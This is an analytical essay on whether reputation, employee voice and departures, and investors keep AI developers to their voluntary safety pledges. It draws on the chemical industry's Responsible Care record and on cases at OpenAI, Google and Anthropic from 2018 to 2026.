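AI companies' pledges are too recent, and the companies' conduct too well hidden, for anyone to measure the pledges' effects properly. The chemical industry has a longer record of such pledges. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

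King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required plants to report their toxic emissions, which gave King and Lenox a kind of data that people studying AI companies lack. Using reports from 1987 to 1996, they weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry. They then compared companies inside the programme with those outside it.

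Companies that joined tended to pollute more than comparable companies that didn't, so they had more room to improve. But King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up their improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Members could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it called for. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

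Later research only partly confirmed this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. In a companion paper, however, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds.

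The difference may arise because an explosion makes the news, injures a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little attention. If so, reputation only partly explains the safer plants, because a company would want to avoid explosions even if nobody heard about them.

Before Responsible Care, an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others. Barnett and King (2008) found that the programme also benefited the industry by reducing this effect. Investors seem to have thought better of chemical companies because of the programme, although members' emissions gave them little reason to. The association later required members to get certified by outside auditors, which addressed one of the programme's main weaknesses.

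### Which pledges reputation sustains

Reputation seems good at getting companies to publish things. Most Seoul signatories produced a framework, and the leading developers scored well on public reporting. It can probably also sustain some costly pledges, if failures are easy to see and would hurt the company too. The fall in chemical accidents fits this pattern. So do Anthropic's costly filters against weapons advice, which outsiders can test by trying to get past them.

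Reputation works much less well for costly conduct that outsiders can't see, where a company saves the most by cutting corners and is least likely to be caught. The low scores for protecting model weights and the dispute over OpenAI's chips are consistent with this. The evidence is imperfect, since a study based on public documents will always make hidden conduct look bad.

Pause commitments are different. Keeping one requires a big sacrifice, but breaking or weakening one is visible, and critics noticed when companies loosened theirs. Four leading developers did it anyway. Either they expected to lose less from damaged reputations than from stopping, or they thought rewriting a promise would hurt their reputations less than breaking it. Both explanations are plausible, and neither suggests that bad publicity alone would hold a company to a pause of several months while its rivals kept going.

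Companies could make reputation a stronger check on their conduct by disclosing more of what outsiders cannot see. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to publish quarterly audited figures for the computing power it gave to alignment research, outsiders would have known within months whether it was on course to meet its pledge, instead of having to wait until the team's leaders resigned.

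## Employees who speak up

Often only a company's staff can see whether it is keeping its public promises. OpenAI's alignment researchers, for example, knew how many chips they were getting long before anyone outside the company did.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members respond when they think an organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things, which he called voice and which ranges from a quiet word with a manager to a public petition. Loyal members are more likely to use voice, because people who care about an organisation put up with more before they give up on it. But Hirschman described voice as "fatally weakened" when the most valuable members left, because managers would have taken their complaints most seriously.

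Employees' complaints can also carry more weight when they are able to leave. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members when leaving is easy and when it is impossible, but are less responsive when leaving is possible but difficult. AI researchers can probably leave fairly easily because rival companies want to hire them, but any shares they would lose make leaving harder and bring them closer to that middle case.

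### Why managers might listen

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a company that ignores its researchers may lose them to a competitor. Staff also learn about problems early, because a model can spend months in training and testing, when the only outsiders who see it are those the company invites. In 2024, for example, former OpenAI employees alleged that the company had allowed GPT-4 to be used in India too soon, against its own safety procedures. Outsiders could hardly have noticed, because the procedures were internal.

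This leverage may not last. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code it added to its own systems, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A company that needs fewer researchers has less to fear from unhappy ones, and fewer people who might notice a broken promise.

### From a breach to a decision

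Suppose an engineer at Alder, the imaginary developer, finds that the filters on its third model miss some conversations about pathogens. She can hold Alder to its pledge only if she realises that releasing the model would break the pledge, she can report this without losing her job, and her report reaches someone able and willing to stop the release.

Even the first step can fail in a large company, because the people who test the filters may not know the release date. And if Alder has promised only "reasonable measures", the engineer may think the filters are poor but be unable to say that anyone has broken a rule.

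Reporting concerns to the right people can also be risky. In an account Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #8*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says he shared a memo about weak security with the board after a major security incident, and received an official warning from human resources. When OpenAI later fired him, he says, he was told the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

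The last step, getting leaders to act on employees' concerns, may be the hardest. According to Washington Post reporting summarised in *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024), OpenAI's leaders went ahead with the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o despite employees' concerns about the schedule, and rushed the safety tests. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

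In a more serious example, two employees warned OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by House Democrats, who relied on The New York Times. If it is accurate, the warning reached people with power, and they put the schedule first. In October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead, so better monitoring might well have prevented it.

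Speaking up probably works best when managers do not know about a problem. The executives in these two cases seem to have known and accepted the risk. An employee can tell such managers more about the danger, but that does not reduce what they expect to lose by waiting.

### Anthropic's internal channels

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names. They can send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board.

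The company must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. Every quarter it must update the board on all such reports, including those it could not confirm. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may provide public notice", so the company decides whether to tell the public.

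Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of a company, in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Any such clause in its agreements must allow safety criticism and must not be secret. A former employee may therefore say that Anthropic is taking too much risk, but the rule does not lift the duty of confidentiality that could stop them from publishing the test results behind that view.

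More people inside the company can see the evidence. Anthropic cut the guaranteed readership of its complete Risk Reports to 200 employees, explaining that some of the information had become too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew. Other staff with regular clearance still get versions with minimal redactions. The 200 can compare the complete report with the public one and object if Anthropic has cut something important. For its most capable models, Anthropic would have to bring in an outside reviewer if it made such cuts. A manager would find it difficult to mislead 200 people, though the rule does not specify who chooses them.

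These rules seem well suited to catching a manager who breaks the policy without the leadership's knowledge. They help much less when the leadership has changed the policy. Once Alder's board has approved weaker wording, its engineer has no breach to report. She can still argue that the board was wrong, but she can no longer cite a rule to support her.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training in February 2026. Employees who saw early discussion of the change may have objected, but the company went ahead. An employee who thinks Anthropic should stop training can say so in the internal feedback on a Risk Report, which goes to the chief executive and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But without the promise, failing to pause is usually not a breach.

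### The weapons pledge that Google's staff won

Employees can also speak up to obtain a pledge. In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

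In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the signers had asked for, because Google could still do other military work.

That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, so the pledge may have cost it revenue. But Google also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so it might have lost the bid anyway.

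Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security, and cited global competition for AI leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently partnered with defence contractors. Some Google employees objected, but the company did not restore the pledge.

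Google's staff won a fairly specific pledge that lasted more than six years, which is more than most outside critics of AI companies have achieved. But they won it when the contract in dispute was small. By 2025 military AI was a much bigger market and Google's rivals were entering it, so Google had more to gain from breaking the pledge and staff needed to apply more pressure to prevent that. Protest had also become riskier. In 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying that they had disrupted its offices.

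### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Such terms weaken both resignation and public criticism, because people who leave over a promise the company broke cannot explain why.

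Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision on shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. All this took about a week. Once the terms were public, keeping them would have brought OpenAI little benefit, so dropping them was a small concession.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more in an open letter that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'*. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms about risk, accept open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential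 information about risks after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board-level safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That hardly answered the letter, since the signers wanted a way to go outside the company when its own channels did not work. In July, whistleblowers asked the American financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to investigate OpenAI's old agreements, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also questioned Altman about the gap between his public comments and reports of the company's conduct, and wanted to know whether federal intervention was necessary.

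Judging by Anthropic's current rule, the campaign against gag clauses had a lasting effect. The request about confidential information was much harder for companies to grant, and Anthropic's policy contains nothing like it. A sensible objection is that an employee who misjudges a risk could reveal how to build a dangerous model or give a rival valuable secrets. An independent body with the right to see confidential material would avoid most of that danger.

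### A petition for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest collective statement by AI employees, was published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government for tools to slow down AI development. It did not ask the employees' own companies to do anything and, as Nolan pointed out, did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told her that "they don't want a pause", but that they wanted to be able to have one later.

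Signing the statement was fairly safe, because the bosses signed it too, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to the three researchers whom OpenAI later fired, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. The number of signatures shows that concern about the pace of AI was widespread inside the companies, but it doesn't show what the signers would do if their employer broke a promise.

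The statement may even make a unilateral pledge easier to drop. Its signers accepted that every company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Employees who believe this are less likely to blame their company for continuing when its rivals do. They might object more strongly if the company broke a conditional pledge, because it could not use its rivals as an excuse.

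The signatures could also make later protests easier. John Schulman signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An employee who privately worries about the pace of development now knows that hundreds of colleagues do too. Amodei and the heads of rival companies backed a coordinated slowdown that September, but this can't be credited entirely to the statement, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the statement appeared.

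### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get companies to agree to keep their models easy to monitor. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

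OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. It suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

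The three denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the executive had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. They said she had clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had kept his managers informed.

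The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages would make a leak harder to investigate, though many people use them for innocent reasons. The researchers' account is more detailed than OpenAI's, but they want to defend their conduct, and they know only the reasons OpenAI gave them.

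Even if OpenAI was right, the way it handled the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while the work was under way. Staff who do not know which messages crossed the line may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether. That would be a serious loss, because evaluators such as METR depend on employees to tell them where to look.

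The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside groups. Meanwhile, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin. The researchers did not get their jobs back, but their worst fear for METR did not come true. In November, OpenAI announced that METR would be one of four organisations assessing its work from inside the company.

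### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a company can break a voluntary pledge without breaking any law. The "right to warn" letter gave this as a reason ordinary protections were not enough.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That rule could help an employee when the two sides disagree about the reason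 for the dismissal.

But the act protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act on them. It does not cover messages to a journalist or to METR. An engineer whose work does not involve managing risk may not qualify for protection.

The act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so breaking one can count as a violation. But Anthropic keeps the framework it publishes under the act separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who reported a breach of a promise made only in the voluntary policy would probably have to show that the breach created a catastrophic danger.

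Under federal securities law, an employee can also give the SEC evidence that a company misled its investors, and the company may not use a contract to prevent this. That would help with a broken pledge only if investors had been misled about it. European Union whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act and sometimes protect people who go public, but they too require a suspected breach of the law. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect employees who report that a company has failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI, whether or not the company has broken a law.

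Most of these gaps would have affected a report about OpenAI's promise of computing power. A researcher who reported in 2024 that the Superalignment team was not getting its 20% would have been describing at worst a broken promise, not a crime or an immediate danger. If OpenAI's leaders had formally cut the figure to 5%, the researcher would have had no broken promise to report.

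## Employees who leave or threaten to leave

An employee who has no broken promise to report can still resign. How much that hurts the company depends on whether it can replace her, whether her colleagues leave too, and whether the public learns why. Alder's sales staff estimate that a four-month delay would cost $2 billion, or about $500 million a month. If one engineer quits over the weakened pledge and the next model slips by a week, Alder loses a little over $100 million, far less than it saved by weakening the pledge. If thirty of the forty people who can run its largest training jobs leave together and the next model slips by six months, Alder loses $3 billion and would have done better to keep its word. Publicity adds to the harm because recruits and legislators also learn why the employees left.

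Leaving can also backfire, since the people who care most about a pledge are the most likely to go. If 30 of Alder's 100 researchers object to breaking it and 20 of them resign, objectors fall from 30% of the researchers to 12.5%, and the next proposal to weaken the pledge meets less resistance. Those who leave may also take their skills to a less careful rival or start a new one. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which became another competitor to OpenAI.

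### The threat that restored Sam Altman

The most powerful threat to leave came from OpenAI's staff in November 2023, and they never had to carry it out. On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered Altman a job leading a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were off the board.

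The directors had no good answer to the letter. OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, and Microsoft already had rights to much of its technology, so the same people could have continued their work at Microsoft. The signers risked little, because Microsoft had promised them all jobs and its chief technology officer had offered to match their pay. Many also had money at stake in Altman's return, because the turmoil had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

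OpenAI's staff used their power against the board that was meant to restrain the company, which is an awkward precedent for anyone hoping that staff will hold a company to its promises. It is unclear whether the dispute was about safety. OpenAI later reported that an outside law firm had found the board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost her seat, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either way, any director who considers overruling the chief executive on a release knows what happened last time. Employees will enforce a pledge only if they want the company to keep it, and those who own shares have a financial reason to want the release.

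### The departures of 2024

The next group to leave thought OpenAI was too careless. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, estimated in August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left. In October Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI disbanded the team he had led, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for much more powerful AI.

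These departures changed what OpenAI disclosed and how it treated departing employees more than how it built models. They exposed the exit agreements, which OpenAI then dropped, and the dispute over computing power. Within two weeks of Leike's departure, the company set up a board safety committee, although Altman sat on it until September. OpenAI has shown no public sign of delaying a model because of the resignations. People left one or a few at a time, so the company could reassign their work or close a team.

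Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. OpenAI lost both men to the company with the firmer promise to pause, which is the kind of penalty Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on. Anthropic withdrew that promise less than two years later.

### Jacob Coxon and the September statements

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on the first stage of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

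Anthropic could easily have replaced Coxon. He had been there for a few months at most and left before his first shares vested, according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). He was also leaving the industry, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), so no rival gained from his departure. Nearly all the pressure came from publicity. His post drew more than 100 million views in two days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Leike's 2024 post had reached about 6 million, according to paddo.

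Part of the difference was that Coxon's former colleagues backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. It is much harder for a company to dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled when its head of alignment science agrees with him.

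It also helped that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the labs and that an organised network of like-minded people helped him choose his moment. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, also sees media coordination, but considers it normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected such a response. In his view, the Hugging Face break-in and that summer's AI advances had made people more likely to react to a resignation than they had been before.

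That comparison also seems about right for the executives' statements. The timing suggests that the resignation mattered, but much of what they announced was probably already under way. The two reasons Amodei gave for his essay were AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic is also unlikely to have settled its commitment to outside evaluators in four days. OpenAI had already paused some training in August. Coxon himself had written that "warning shots" like the break-in had made agreements between American labs more viable.

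The executives also had political reasons to speak. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz reported that members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Publicly putting safety first may have looked like the industry's best chance of avoiding a crackdown on terms set by others. Coxon's post probably added to this pressure, though Lambert suspects that most of the politicians were taking up an issue that was already gaining attention.

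If Coxon had not resigned, Amodei would probably still have published something similar that autumn, though it is less likely that three rivals would have endorsed it the same day. So the resignation probably explains the date and the show of unity more than the plan itself. It is also weak evidence that departures make companies keep their pledges, because Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise, and Amodei's proposed slowdown fell well short of the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon had suggested might be necessary.

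### Whether cautious staff should leave

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI, a few weeks later, had less visible effect. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures. After three and a half years, he was among its longest-serving employees and probably much harder to replace than Coxon was at Anthropic. But he left alone, and the public had heard a similar warning a month earlier.

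On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to found modern AI, published an open letter urging researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also wrote that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and that he feared others were doing the same. Bengio had an interest in persuading them to leave, since he was inviting readers to join efforts like LawZero, his own nonprofit. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so he could also offer some of them another place to work.

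If the people who know the technology best stay and keep building it, the public may reasonably think that the danger is small. A safety team also helps a company recruit and reassure regulators, even when managers ignore its advice.

Bengio conceded that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. They can test unreleased models and notice when the company quietly breaks a rule. Hubinger seems to share much of Coxon's view of the danger, but he stayed at Anthropic. He said the company was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. People took his public agreement with Coxon seriously because he still worked there.

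Staying therefore seems most defensible for people who can still change a decision or are willing to speak publicly, and least defensible for those who have stopped expecting to do either. Coxon described many colleagues as having accepted the race and got on with their work. An employee in that position gives the company her labour and reputation but puts little pressure on it.

Some people can leave and still see the evidence. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, as he explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). An evaluator with access can examine several companies, and its staff do not depend on any one of them for their shares. But there are few such jobs, and the companies still decide how much evaluators may see.

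### A proposal for a conditional walkout

A researcher who stops work alone gives up her pay and barely slows AI development. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge. Each signer would promise to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every frontier lab had signed. The proposal left both numbers open and suggested seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Signers could take leave, walk out, or stay at work and do only safety research.

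The plan would begin with a survey of which version researchers would accept. A secure website would then collect pledges under real names, check where each signer worked, and keep the names secret. It would publish a running count for each lab, with the labs' names disguised. Once every lab had N signers, the site would release their names and the stoppage would begin.

The trigger protects signers from stopping while their rivals carry on, but it also lets staff at the least worried lab block a stoppage by not signing. If N is 100, and 300 people sign at OpenAI, 250 at Anthropic and 40 at xAI, nobody stops. Leaving out xAI and the Chinese labs would make the trigger easier to reach, but those labs could catch up during the stoppage. One reader of the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind, so a year-long stoppage would need xAI's staff to join.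 A fixed number is also a crude measure, because 100 people could be most of the key researchers at one company and a small fraction of them at another.

Secrecy protects signers while there are few of them. Publishing their names makes it embarrassing to back out, but it also gives employers a list of people to dismiss. Verifying signers is a harder problem. If the site does not check who works where, pranksters or managers could sign in bulk and trigger a walkout that few employees join. The obvious check is a message to a work email address, which the employer may be able to read. The author had found no risk-free method. The fear of discovery is realistic, given that OpenAI reportedly looked through the personal phones of the safety researchers it fired in October. A trusted law firm could inspect payslips in person, but it would then hold the list of names that signers wanted to protect.

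Even if the list stayed secret, signers would be exposed once the stoppage began. Workers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and by one estimate, about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad. Signers could also lose unvested shares. A researcher with $4 million in shares vesting evenly over two years might lose $500,000 by taking three months' unpaid leave, but all $4 million if the company fired her. American labour law protects some joint protests over working conditions, but it is unclear whether it would cover a stoppage meant to slow a whole industry. Chinese researchers could face much worse than losing their jobs.

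The author could not lead the project, and there is no public sign that anyone had run the survey or opened the website by December 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* gathered more than a thousand names two months after the proposal, but its signers did not promise to stop work. The closest precedent is still the letter that restored Altman, but its signers had another employer ready to hire them, with matching pay and the boss they wanted. A fund for lost wages could supply some of that security, as could universities willing to sponsor visas, but nobody is likely to replace shares worth millions.

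The author thinks the count would be useful even if it never reached the trigger, because a promise to give something up is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. That is true of a high count, but a low one might only show that people did not trust the website, and companies could still cite it as proof that their staff were content.

### When AI does more of the research

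Employees can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave only while the company needs them. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

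These figures suggest that staff still have a lot of leverage. Suppose that AI leads 26% of Alder's research and half the researchers walk out. If the AI can carry on without them, Alder keeps that 26% and half of the remaining 74%, or 63% of its output. If the AI's work needs as much supervision as before, output falls to about 50%. Faster progress also means that each month of lost work puts a developer further behind its rivals.

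But employees' leverage is likely to shrink as AI automates their work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company with a good one could probably keep operating through a strike. Before then, leverage is likely to shift from the many engineers whose tasks AI can do to the few people who direct the AI and decide what it should try. A walkout would then need fewer people, but they would be the ones with the most shares to lose. However, Marks thinks that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

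## Investors, business partners and large customers

As AI takes over more of the research, a developer needs fewer researchers but more chips, and more money to pay for them. Investors provide capital and customers provide revenue. Cloud and chip companies provide computing power, and some also sell the developer's models on their own platforms. Any of them could refuse to deal with a developer because it broke a safety pledge or because it kept one.

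Shareholders bear only a small part of the danger. Suppose Alder's shares are worth $500 billion, and releasing its third model early carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. Waiting would cost shareholders $2 billion. Releasing early would cost them $500 million on average, so they prefer it, although it would cost everyone else $10 billion on average. If the chance were 1 in 100, shareholders would lose $5 billion on average and would want Alder to wait. Investors therefore have a reason to support a pledge if they think the company itself is in serious danger, but much less reason if most of the harm would fall on strangers.

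### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks. One is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers often require safety measures from the businesses they cover, but they have little power to do so for a risk they won't insure.

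Anthropic's prospectus gave investors little reason to expect the company to pause on its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but thinks the rest of its proposed slowdown has to apply across the industry. The company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

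Public shareholders have almost no power to change this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9%, so they would decide a vote only if most of the founders could not agree. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no votes. This structure protects Anthropic both from shareholders who want it to release a model early and from any who want it to keep a promise.

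Shareholders can still sell, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and hurt employees who own shares. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. It will need far more revenue or more investors, and a long pause would make both harder to get.

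A short pause may not drive investors away. Anthropic announced its pause on releasing new advanced models eleven days after its shares began trading. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, after falling below it in their first week. Investors evidently did not treat the pause as a disaster, though other news could explain the rise, and they may have taken the unreleased models as a sign of strength.

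### OpenAI's delayed offering

Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that the company had a lot to do, including working out what safety and alignment would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that market conditions were not the reason.

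Altman may have delayed the IPO because he thought new shareholders would make expensive safety decisions harder. But Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, point out that public fear of AI had risen sharply that week, and shares are harder to sell to a frightened public. On either explanation, Altman was deciding when to deal with investors, and they were not holding him to a promise.

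OpenAI's existing investors have not held it to its commitments in its best-known disputes. In November 2023, Microsoft's job offer to Altman helped defeat the board that had dismissed him. Some investors put in more money in October 2024, but neither they nor OpenAI have said that they demanded the computing power the company had promised to alignment research.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to protect its mission from investors through its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says this purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

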